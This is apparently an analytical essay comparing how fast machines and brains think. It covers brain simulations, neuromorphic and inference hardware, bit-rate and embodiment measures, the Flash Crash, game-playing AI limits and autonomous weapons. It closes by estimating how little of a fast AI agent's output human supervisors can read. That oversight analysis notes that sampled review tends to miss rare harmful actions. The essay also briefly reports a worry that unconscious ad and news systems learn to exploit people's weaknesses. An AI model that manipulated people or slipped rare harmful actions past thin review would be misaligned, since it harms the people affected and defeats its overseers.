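In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this machine to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran on 18,432 of the machine's two-processor nodes and sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Brain simulations use supercomputers inefficiently because each spike is a tiny message that goes to thousands of scattered places. The average message was 357 bytes, and sending messages of that size individually would use only about 4% of a network link's capacity. Feng and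 colleagues therefore had the machine bundle them. Real spikes take time to arrive, so the machine could also send some of them early and hold them until they were due.

### Heat and power density

Another defence of the 10,000 figure doesn't involve counting operations. A commenter on Erdil's post compared how much power processors and brains use for their volume. A modern processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. Assuming that it is a millimetre thick, this is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. The commenter put the brain at about 10 watts over 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre:

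1,000 ÷ 0.01 = 100,000

When a chip can tolerate more power, engineers usually use that power to raise the clock rate. The commenter therefore expects that once engineers can run the brain's computations in silicon, they will be able to run them many times faster. This fits the evidence that neurons fire slowly largely to save energy.

The exact ratio means little because it depends on the assumed thickness of the processor. Assuming a centimetre instead of a millimetre, to leave room for cooling, lowers it from 100,000 to 10,000, which matches Yudkowsky and Soares's figure. The ratio also compares power, not speed. If AI hardware uses 30 to 3,000 times as much energy per operation as the brain, as Sharma estimates, a power ratio of 100,000 would allow only about 30 to 3,000 times as many operations in the same volume. The argument makes a large speedup plausible but doesn't support any particular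 number.

The total power would be large but not impossible to supply. A machine as efficient as the brain would need 20 watts × 10,000, or 200 kilowatts, to think 10,000 times as fast. With the lower efficiency that Sharma estimates, a machine would need 6 to 600 megawatts. The upper figure is as much as a very large data centre uses.

### Hardware that already runs 10,000 times faster than neurons

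Detailed brain simulations on general-purpose supercomputers can run slower than real brains. A simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer took up to 32 seconds to reproduce one second of activity, according to GeekWire. The simulation divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, far more detail than most researchers think is necessary to match what a brain can do.

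Researchers at Heidelberg University have built a system, BrainScaleS-1, with electronic circuits whose voltages change as a neuron's would, but about 10,000 times as fast. It is much faster because the circuits imitate neurons directly instead of calculating what they do. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) used it to run a network modelled on a small piece of cortex. The system, which was made with manufacturing technology from 1999, ran more than a year of the network's activity in 53 minutes.

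This is the speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares calculated, but in a very small network. The original model has 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The researchers had to shrink it to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses to fit it on the wafer, and the shrunken network couldn't learn because its synapses couldn't change. Getting data in and out was also slow. Changing the settings and running 10 seconds of network time took about 10 seconds of real time, no faster than a brain. The full speedup appeared only in long runs with little data going in or out.

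A wafer holds up to about 43 million synapses, so a network with the brain's 100 trillion would take about 2.3 million wafers. Schmidt and colleagues assume that each wafer's system draws at most 2 kilowatts, for a total of up to 4.7 gigawatts. Modern manufacturing would greatly reduce this. But spikes would have to travel between wafers in one ten-thousandth of the time they take to cross a brain, and the researchers point out that communication is already the limit for large digital simulations. For small simulations, the limit is the shortest chain of instructions that depend on one another.

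Chips for language models are getting close to the same speed. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, or 64 multiplications in a row if one counts two per layer, as Erdil does. At 17,000 tokens a second, the Taalas chip takes about 0.9 microseconds for each. The table compares this with other hardware, treating one round of neural responses as equivalent to one multiplication:

| Hardware | Time per step | Speed relative to neurons |
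|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 5 milliseconds | 1 |
| A100, multiplication that uses the chip well | 100 microseconds | 50 |
| A100, smallest multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 1,100 |
| Taalas chip | 0.9 microseconds | 5,400 |
| BrainScaleS-1 | 0.5 microseconds | 10,000 |

Measured this way, some existing machines take their steps several thousand times faster than neurons. Comparing clock rates overstates this lead by a factor of about a thousand or more.

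The fastest machines in the table run small, fixed networks. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* reports that AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, and that Taalas's second chip is for models with about 20 billion parameters. Such models are more than twice the size of Llama 3.1 8B but far smaller than the leading models.

Nobody has shown that a machine could learn at such speeds. Training also happens in sequence, because each batch of examples adjusts the parameters that the next batch uses. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) estimates that with chips like the H100 and current methods, moving data would reduce efficiency in training runs above 10^28 operations, and delays between steps would make runs above 10^31 infeasible. The suggested remedies are larger batches and models with fewer, wider layers, but both may be difficult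 to achieve.

### What companies sell

OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, 15 times Erdil's limit of 50. Most of the gain comes from moving data faster, which fits Erdil's explanation for the limit. Cerebras (2026) reports that each of its wafers can read 21 petabytes a second from memory, about 10,000 times as much as an A100. Clock rates can't account for the gain because they have stayed at one or two billion cycles a second.

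A person in conversation speaks about 200 words a minute, or 3.5 tokens a second. Sol therefore writes about 200 times faster than a person speaks, and would need to write about 35,000 tokens a second to be 10,000 times faster. The Taalas chip reaches about half that speed, but with a much weaker model.

Companies could run models faster if customers paid for it. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated how quickly a model could produce a token if engineers spread it over hundreds or thousands of A100s. Each multiplication would take 4 to 5 microseconds, and a model with 160 in a row would need about 0.7 milliseconds per token, compared with about 250 milliseconds for a person to read a word. Splitting the work among more chips makes each chip less efficient but speeds up the model. If the chips work at a fifth of their previous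 efficiency, each token costs five times as much but arrives 25 times sooner. The gains stop when each multiplication takes only a microsecond or two, because memory and network delays then take up most of the time. Cerebras also warns that beyond a certain point, adding more GPUs makes a model slower.

Steinhardt's forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, used the same trade-off. It estimated that a leading model in 2030 would process words 5 times as fast as a person, or 125 times as fast for five times the price per operation. Sol's fastest mode already exceeds the higher figure, at about 180 times average reading speed. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* speculates that a model might eventually write a whole program in about 10 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds. This would require many improvements at once, including hard-wired chips, more powerful cooling and tokens that each represent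 a larger piece of a program. The author doubts that anyone would need programs so quickly.

Even a very fast machine may not reach its conclusions much sooner than a person, because the time a thought takes depends on both the time per step and the number of steps:

speedup = (how many times faster each step is) ÷ (how many times more steps the machine needs)

Yudkowsky and Soares's figure applies to a machine that does the same kind of thinking as a brain in about the same number of steps, but today's language models work differently. A commenter on Erdil's post argued that fast components let a machine with a worse algorithm match people, much as a badly built motorcycle can outrun a good bicycle.

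In the test described earlier, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 10,000 hidden tokens in 267 seconds before answering. If each token takes 200 steps, as in Erdil's estimate, the model took 2 million steps. A person who solved the same problem in five minutes would have had time for 60,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. The machine would have taken its steps nearly 40 times as fast but finished only about half a minute sooner.

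## Can one measure compare a brain with a machine?

An advanced typist copies English at 120 words a minute, and GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode writes up to 750 tokens a second. Depending on the measure, the machine leads the typist by a factor of ten million, by a few hundred or not at all:

| Measure | Typist | Machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of parts | 200 spikes per second | 2 × 10^9 clock cycles per second | 10^7 |
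| Text produced | 10 bits per second | 3,000 bits per second | 300 |
| Computing capacity | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |

The first row uses Bostrom's figures for a neuron's peak rate and a processor's clock rate.

The second row assumes four characters per token and one bit per character:

750 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 3,000 bits/s

At 4.8 characters per token, the result is 3,600. One bit per character is only a round figure, but it cancels out of the ratio if the typist and the model copy the same page.

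The third row compares Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain with a single NVIDIA H100. Under Carlsmith's wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the H100 could have 100 times the brain's computing power or one hundredth of it. A very large model also needs more than one chip, and typing uses only part of a brain.

None of the rows shows how long it takes to finish the page. Sol would write 500 tokens in about 0.7 seconds. If it also took 2.5 seconds to start, as GPT-6 Astra did in one test, it would finish the page roughly 75 times faster than the typist.

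On some measures, a higher value doesn't mean a better system. In June 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a laboratory to pursue AI that exceeds the powers of the human brain. In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist Burnett (2025) objected that "powerful" means nothing until someone names a measure. He pointed out that any working language model is already more powerful than a brain if power is measured in watts.

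### Bits depend on who is predicting

The number of bits in a message depends on how likely the recipient thought it was. The typist produces about 10 bits per second for a reader who knows English well, but the same keystrokes carry 47 bits per second for someone who knows only the alphabet and considers all 26 letters equally likely. Someone who already has the manuscript learns only where the typist made mistakes.

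An ordinary computer can generate a billion random-looking bits a second, 100 million times the typist's rate, and no thought goes into them. It usually does this with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a very long sequence. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can predict every bit, so for them the entropy is zero. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an observer with limited computing power who doesn't know the seed can't tell a good generator's output from true randomness.

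For language models too, the amount of information in a text depends on the observer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token and found three to four times less entropy when a model was continuing its own text than when it was reading other text. For one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the median was about 0.03 bits per token on its own chat replies and 2.5 on web pages. Multiplying these medians by the writing speed wouldn't give a true information rate, because a few very uncertain tokens may hold most of the information. When five models processed one another's answers, each was least uncertain with its own.

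Part of this certainty comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert entropy into an effective number of choices for the next token. A model that hesitates between eight equally likely tokens has eight choices, or 3 bits. In the Llama models they tested, assistant training cut the number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. At 750 tokens a second, that would change the output from:

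750 × log2 12 = 2,700 bits/s

to:

750 × log2 1.2 = 200 bits/s

The second rate is only 20 times the typist's, although the text appears just as fast. Sol's entropy may be quite different, but the example shows that 3,000 bits per second measures the information a reader of English receives, not how many choices the model makes.

### A proof and small talk can have the same bit rate

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt adds no uncertainty of its own. This puts a surprisingly low limit on its information throughput. Suppose a user types a question of 100 characters, or about 100 bits, and the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. At 750 tokens a second, this takes 13.3 seconds. However long the answer is, it can't contain more information about the question than the question itself did:

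100 bits ÷ 13.3 s = 7.5 bits/s

By the strict definition, the model's throughput is now lower than the typist's. If the model copied a page instead, its throughput would be about 3,000 bits per second, because everything it wrote would depend on new input.

The user can still learn a great deal from the answer, because they don't know what the model learned in training and may not be able to do the reasoning themselves. Shannon's theory doesn't account for limits on reasoning. A reader with unlimited computing power could derive a mathematical proof from its axioms, and so would gain no information from seeing it. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games better than any person using only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning method take up little space, so in Shannon's terms the program gained almost no information.

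Another proposed measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It can be estimated roughly by training a model on the data and plotting how its prediction errors fall. The area between the curve and its final level indicates how much the model learned. With random digits, the errors never fall, so the area is zero. With a file that repeats one line, they fall almost at once, so the area is small. A varied collection of text has a much larger area because the model keeps finding patterns for a long time. An animal photograph with its pixels shuffled has high entropy but almost no structure to learn.

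Epiplexity distinguishes an informative text from noise better than entropy does, but it doesn't measure the speed or quality of thought. Its value also depends on the learner. Finzi and colleagues warn that structure in the data may be useless for a particular task. Takahashi and Hayashi, who use epiplexity in their measure of learning per joule, describe their results as relative to a chosen test, not universal.

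No measure of this kind shows whether a page is worth reading. At one bit per character, a 2,400-character page carries 2,400 bits whether it contains a proof or small talk. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but Sol could also write pages of chat at the same bit rate.

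### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Instead of comparing people and machines on one rate, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compares the ratio of two. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines the embodiment factor as:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication rate

The seconds cancel, so the result is the number of operations a system does for each bit it communicates. Lawrence's figures are rough:

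| | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10^10 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Communication rate | 10^9 bits/s | 100 bits/s |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10^16 |

Lawrence infers that people can share only a tiny fraction of what their brains compute. He compares a person to a Formula 1 car with bicycle wheels, and a computer to a go-kart, which has a small engine but suitable tyres. Because people can't transmit their thoughts directly, they have to build models of one another and guess what others know and want.

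One of his examples is a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A woman's partner comes home, finds her sitting silently, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she realizes her partner knows that her mother is seriously ill. The sound of a kettle carries hardly any information by itself, but it means a lot to two people who know each other well.

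Lawrence also suggests that the sense of self, and perhaps consciousness, may have arisen from this need to model minds. Computers can pool huge amounts of data, so they can predict what people will do without understanding them as another person would. He therefore worries less about conscious machines than about unconscious systems, such as those that choose adverts and news, learning to exploit people's weaknesses.

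The factor of 10^16 depends directly on the estimate for the brain, which Lawrence marked with a question mark. That estimate is the computing power that one research group thought a full brain simulation would need. His later lecture *The New World* compares the brain to a 16-petaflop weather computer, which has about a sixtieth of that power, although a table in the same lecture still lists a billion billion calculations a second. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would reduce the human factor to 10^13, and his range of 10^13 to 10^17 gives factors from 10^11 to 10^15. All of these are far above 10, so the contrast holds despite the uncertainty about the brain.

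A bigger problem is that Lawrence counts the information in a person's words but every bit that passes through a computer's network connection. Counting a language model's words as well gives a very different result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does about 3.2 × 10^10 operations per token, and a token of four characters carries about 4 bits:

3.2 × 10^10 operations ÷ 4 bits = 8 × 10^9 operations per bit

A model that used a trillion parameters per token would have an embodiment factor of about 5 × 10^11, which is within the human range. By this measure, a language model communicating in words is therefore much closer to a person than to Lawrence's computer.

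But a company can copy everything a model has learned to another machine without putting it into words. A trillion-parameter model can fit in 500 gigabytes, which would take a little over an hour to send over Lawrence's one-gigabit connection. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 13,000 years to send the same amount. This supports Lawrence's point that machines can share what they have learned in a way people can't.

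His conclusions about understanding are less secure. *The New World* claims that a computer can't understand the depth of a famous six-word story about unworn baby shoes, because it can't model human complexity. But language models can now explain why the story is sad. They learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had the relevant experiences, so a machine evidently doesn't need a person's embodiment factor to say sensible things about grief.

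Lawrence (2026) still uses the embodiment factor and expresses it as a time, 20 minutes for a computer and 5 billion years for a person. These are presumably the times each would need to communicate the results of one second's computation. He also applies the factor to Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French editor who, after a stroke, could communicate only by blinking, at about 6 bits a minute. By Lawrence's figures, that is around 300 times slower than ordinary speech, so Bauby's embodiment factor was about 300 times higher, although his thinking need not have changed.

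### Speed against quality

A smaller model is usually faster, but its answers tend to be worse. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says that developers have always had to choose between speed and intelligence. OpenAI also says that real-time speed used to require a smaller or more specialized model. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small model for writing software. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that it produced over 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. That is a third more than Sol, a much stronger model, produced on Cerebras hardware six months later.

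Users of faster hardware can also spend the time it saves on more reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same models at different reasoning levels. More reasoning generally improves a model's score at first, but the gains typically level off.

People also give up some accuracy for speed when they skim a page. A fair comparison therefore measures how long a person and a machine each take to do the same task to the same standard. Copying a page allows a nearly fair comparison, because both can do it almost perfectly. For original writing, a reader would have to judge the results without knowing who wrote them.

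Speed and reliability also interact. Suppose a fast model takes one minute and succeeds half the time, while a slow model takes three minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. If each attempt is independent and the user can recognize a failure and try again, the average time to a success is:

(time per attempt + time to check it) ÷ chance of success

If checking takes no time, the fast model needs 2 minutes on average and the slow one 3.3. But if a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt, the fast model needs 22 minutes and the slow one 14.4. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, more attempts don't help, so the fast model's extra speed has little value.

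### Learning from few examples

A system can write quickly but still need a great many examples to learn. Lawrence noted in 2017 that AlphaGo had played over 30 million games, more than anyone could play in a lifetime, before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Language models need far more words than children do. The small model in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) was trained on about 230 billion words to reach 74% on a grammar test where guessing would score about 50%. That is about 2,300 times the roughly 100 million words a child has heard by the age of 13. The paper calls the comparison illustrative because children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, while the model learned only from text.

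A system that needs more examples can still finish learning sooner. At a child's pace, 230 billion words would last about 30,000 years. But training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this model, with 160 million parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3 × 10^20 operations. A single B200 running at a fifth of its rated speed could do that in four days. That is less than a thousandth of 13 years, though the model would have learned far less than a 13-year-old.

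Language models trained on about as many words as a child hears don't match children's results. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested models on binding, the rules that determine whom words like "him" and "himself" can refer to. After 10 million words, the models did better than chance, as four-year-olds do. But they levelled off at about 75% even with 100 million words, while children reach 90% by age six.

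Children also get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t as:

odds ∝ t^κ

If children accumulated experience at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and a 10% increase in age would raise the odds by 10%. The estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3, so the same increase roughly triples the odds. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

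Frank also trained versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The estimates of κ for these models clustered around 1, so the models showed no acceleration. Frank acknowledges that part of the children's apparent gain may come from getting better at speaking rather than at learning words. GPT-2 is also a weak guide to the models of 2026, which have been trained on vastly more text and can learn a new word from its context.

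Evidence about learning within a single session has changed quickly. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) tested people and a GPT model on a game in which players see numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which other numbers fit. People generalized sensibly from one example, but the GPT model needed several.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a harder version of this ability by putting a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1%, although people could solve every game. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On the levels it completed, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That comparison leaves out the levels it failed, where it may have learned much more slowly.

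Scores also depend on how the testers set up the model. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and compress the record of what it had done. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December, also with a special setup. Models still need far more text than people to learn a language, but once trained, the best ones can learn some new games from about as little experience as a person.

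### Which gaps survive rough numbers

Zheng and Meister defend rough estimates in their discussion of photographic memory. If someone really could take in 100 bits per second instead of 10, they argue, the difference would be "nothing dramatic" beside a million-fold gap between what the senses collect and what people act on. This is a good argument when the gap is much larger than the possible error. If each side of a comparison could be wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of 100:

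| Comparison | Estimated ratio | Ratio if it is 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate to a neuron's peak firing rate | 10^7 | 10^5 |
| Sensory input to behaviour, in bits per second | 10^6 to 10^8 | 10^4 to 10^6 |
| Words a small model reads to words a child hears | 2,300 | 23 |
| Sol's text output to a typist's | 300 | 3 |
| One H100's FLOP/s to a brain's | 1 | 0.01 |

The first three gaps are much larger than the likely measurement error. The gap in text output is more reliable than it looks, because people can time both the typist and the model directly. If both copy the same page, even a twofold error is unlikely. We can't tell from the last comparison which side is ahead. We can't tell from joules per word either, because hidden reasoning alone can change the model's energy use by a factor of 20.

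Allowing for a factor of 100 doesn't help when the two sides count different things. Lawrence's ratio for a computer rose from 10 to about 10 billion when the measure changed from raw data to words. The lead in clock rate is as large as any in the table, but that comparison also counts different things on each side.

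## Where do machines already decide faster than people, and can people keep up?

A machine's speed advantage matters in practice only if it lets the machine act before people can respond. Zheng and Meister expect this to happen on the roads. Engineers designed roads, bridges and junctions for drivers who process about 10 bits per second. They write that when the last human driver retires, we can rebuild this infrastructure for machines that process kilobits per second, and that people should then keep off it because they would be too slow.

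The snail's problem is latency more than throughput, because the car arrives before the snail can get out of the way. Latency matters to drivers too. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 28 metres every second. Hard braking that cuts its speed by 7 metres per second every second stops it in 55 metres, whether a person or a computer is driving. Adding the distance covered before braking, a person who takes a second to react stops after 83 metres, and a computer that reacts in a tenth of a second stops after 58 metres.

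The argument that machines will outpace human decisions therefore needs more than a difference in bits per second. It has these premises:

- Machines can notice, decide and act sooner than people in the activity in question.
- Acting sooner changes the outcome.
- The machines' decisions are good enough at that speed.
- People let the machines act without waiting for approval.
- People can't keep control in some other way, such as by setting limits in advance or slowing the machines down.

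Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power doubles every two years. But more computing power doesn't guarantee good decisions, and people decide whether machines may act without approval. Trading, video games and air defence give some evidence of how often all five premises hold at once.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Computers make most of the trades on US stock markets. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, quote an estimate that algorithms accounted for 92% of the volume in 2019. On 6 May 2010, prices fell sharply and recovered within about 40 minutes, an event now known as the Flash Crash. It began in the market for E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' report on what happened:

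| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000. Standing offers to buy have shrunk to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange halts trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilize |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
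| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The E-mini fell for 13 minutes, which gave people plenty of time to react but very little to work out why prices were falling. The program's instructions did as much harm as its speed. It was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When traders quickly buy and resell the same contracts, volume rises even though nobody has bought them to keep, and a program that follows volume then sells faster.

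Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to show that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed, didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These traders' programs buy and resell within seconds or less, and they weren't prepared to hold enough of the contracts being sold. Together with slower market makers, who also earn money by buying from sellers and reselling to buyers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the selling program had to sell.

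The same records contain evidence of an advantage that may come from speed alone. On the three days before the crash, when high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next and stayed higher for 20 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this with "stale quote sniping". If a trader has offered to sell at $100 and news makes the contract worth $101, a rival who reacts a fraction of a second sooner can buy at $100 before the seller withdraws the offer. The rival doesn't need better judgement, and usually has to beat another machine rather than a person.

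### Price swings that last less than a second

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much shorter events, in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day. Two of their examples, a crash and a spike, each lasted 25 milliseconds, about a tenth of the time a person takes to react to a light.

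Johnson and colleagues' journal paper *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) reports that longer market crashes and spikes followed a power law, a statistical pattern in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a fixed rule. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They compare the first figure with the 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster takes to realize that her king is in checkmate. They argue that people drop out of the market at these timescales and leave it to machines.

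Their explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple, so many of them do the same thing at once. In their model, each program looks at the last m price movements, and the number of different strategies is 2^(m+1). With N traders, the number of strategies per trader is:

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

If 100 traders look at only three movements, they share 16 strategies, and η is 0.16. About six traders use each strategy, so they tend to buy or sell together and the price jumps. If they look at nine movements, there are 1,024 strategies, and traders seldom crowd into the same one. The model reproduces the sudden jumps, but it doesn't show that crowding caused them in the real market. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that testing other explanations might require data on who made each trade.

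Henrichs and colleagues found evidence for a simpler cause. They counted 526 such events in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The 2021 total includes 492 on a single day in January, when investors who had bet against certain shares had to buy them back quickly. In many events, one jump in the best available price accounted for nearly the whole move. The largest jumps tended to follow small volumes of trading, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened beforehand.

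This suggests the market had briefly run short of offers. If the best offer to buy a share is $100 and the next is $99, one sale that uses up the first offer makes the price fall 1% at once. A person could trigger that as easily as a program could. Single large orders set off 60% of these events in 2007 and 2008. Henrichs and colleagues lacked the full record of standing orders, so their evidence is indirect, but it weakens the inference that a fast event came from a fast decision. People still can't intervene during such an event, whether a person or a program started it.

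### What limits on game-playing programs were meant to isolate

Game researchers have tested the effect of speed by slowing their programs down. In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player runs an economy and directs an army at the same time, without taking turns. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper that introduced a version of the game for AI research, reports that people take 30 to 300 actions per minute and that professionals often exceed 500 in bursts. Some programs managed tens of thousands. Despite this speed, no program had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player, before DeepMind's AlphaStar, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

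AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in matches DeepMind announced in January 2019. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it saw. DeepMind concluded that the program won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

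But these averages are misleading. TLO's figure includes many rapid repeated keystrokes, and DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. A burst during a battle can matter more than a minute of routine actions. AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its side without moving a camera. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls the claim that greater speed and accuracy won the matches "mostly correct", but finds it hard to determine how much they mattered.

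Vinyals and colleagues consulted professional players and set stricter limits on a later version. It had to view the game through a camera, and it could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. It acted about 110 milliseconds after seeing something. It also decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice a surprise. The limits were meant to show how well it chose its actions, because StarCraft's designers had assumed that players would act at human speed, and a much faster player would in effect be playing a different game.

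Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. When Vinyals and colleagues tightened the limit on actions, it played much worse. Raising the limit also made it worse, possibly because training then refined small manoeuvres more than it developed varied strategies. This suggests that a system can rely on speed in place of a better plan, but it doesn't mean that slowing down a trained player would help.

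Experiments with other games also separate speed from skill:

- *Dota 2.* OpenAI's agents for this team game reacted in 167 to 267 milliseconds, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The paper compares this with 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and expects people to be slower during a real game. The agents beat a professional team, but they had a small advantage in reaction time.
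- *Capture the flag.* *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) measured how long agents took to respond to opponents. An average response time of up to 375 milliseconds didn't affect an agent's chance of winning, and at 448 milliseconds it still won 85% of its games.

A recent StarCraft system relies much less on speed than the early programs did. In Vinyals and colleagues' system, one network chose every action, but *JEV-Star* (2026) divides the work. A fast controller called JEV chooses actions, making at most one request per second, while GPT-6 reconsiders the goals about once per minute of game time and when something important happens. The combination won all four of its games at difficulty levels 5 to 7 and lost its only game at level 8. Without GPT-6, JEV ran out of time at level 2. These are very few games,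 but they show a slow planner directing a faster controller, roughly as people would have to do to stay in charge of fast machines.

### Weapons that fire before a person can check

In air defence, a slow response can be fatal, so some weapons already fire without waiting for approval. One is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it detects targets, identifies threats among them, tracks them and fires up to 75 rounds a second. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. A sailor could press a button in that time but could hardly check whether the radar was right, especially if several missiles arrived together.

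Phalanx needs speed, but speed would be useless without accurate tracking and a reliable way to tell missiles from other aircraft. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. That is hundreds of times longer than a human reaction time, but the crew had little to judge by except the system's own classification. The ministry also identified the classification criteria, the Patriot crew's training and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification signal as among the causes.

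US policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. The directive exempts from these approvals systems such as Phalanx, which defend ships and bases against sudden attacks while an operator supervises.

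With this approach, people exercise most of their judgement before an attack, when they decide where to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. This works best in predictable surroundings. A ship in open sea with no friendly aircraft nearby can use a simple rule much more safely than a battery under a busy flight path.

### How much can one person read?

With AI agents, which carry out long tasks by writing text and code and operating software, people often have more time to decide but far more material to check. At GPT-6 Astra's standard speed of 54 tokens a second, an agent that wrote without stopping would produce:

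54 tokens/s × 3,600 s × 0.96 words/token = about 187,000 words per hour

A person who reads 238 words a minute gets through about 14,300 in that time.

| Agents | Words written in an hour | Hours needed to read them | Share one person can read in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 54 tokens a second | 187,000 | 13 | 8% |
| 10 at 54 tokens a second | 1.9 million | 131 | 0.8% |
| 100 at 54 tokens a second | 19 million | 1,300 | 0.08% |
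| 1 at 750 tokens a second | 2.6 million | 182 | 0.6% |

These are upper limits on the agents' output, because agents often have to wait for programs to run or web pages to load. But people also take longer to check work than to read it. To judge whether a program is safe, a reviewer may have to run it, look up what it depends on and think about what could go wrong.

Someone who reads a random 8% of an agent's output has only an 8% chance of seeing any particular passage. Such a sample works well for estimating how often the agent makes common mistakes, but it will probably miss one rare, harmful action.

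However, a supervisor doesn't need to read everything. Managers don't read every note their employees write, and most of an agent's text is intermediate work that has no effect outside the computer. If people review only the actions that matter, such as payments, deletions and changes to live software, the number of reviewers needed is:

reviewers = agents × important actions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

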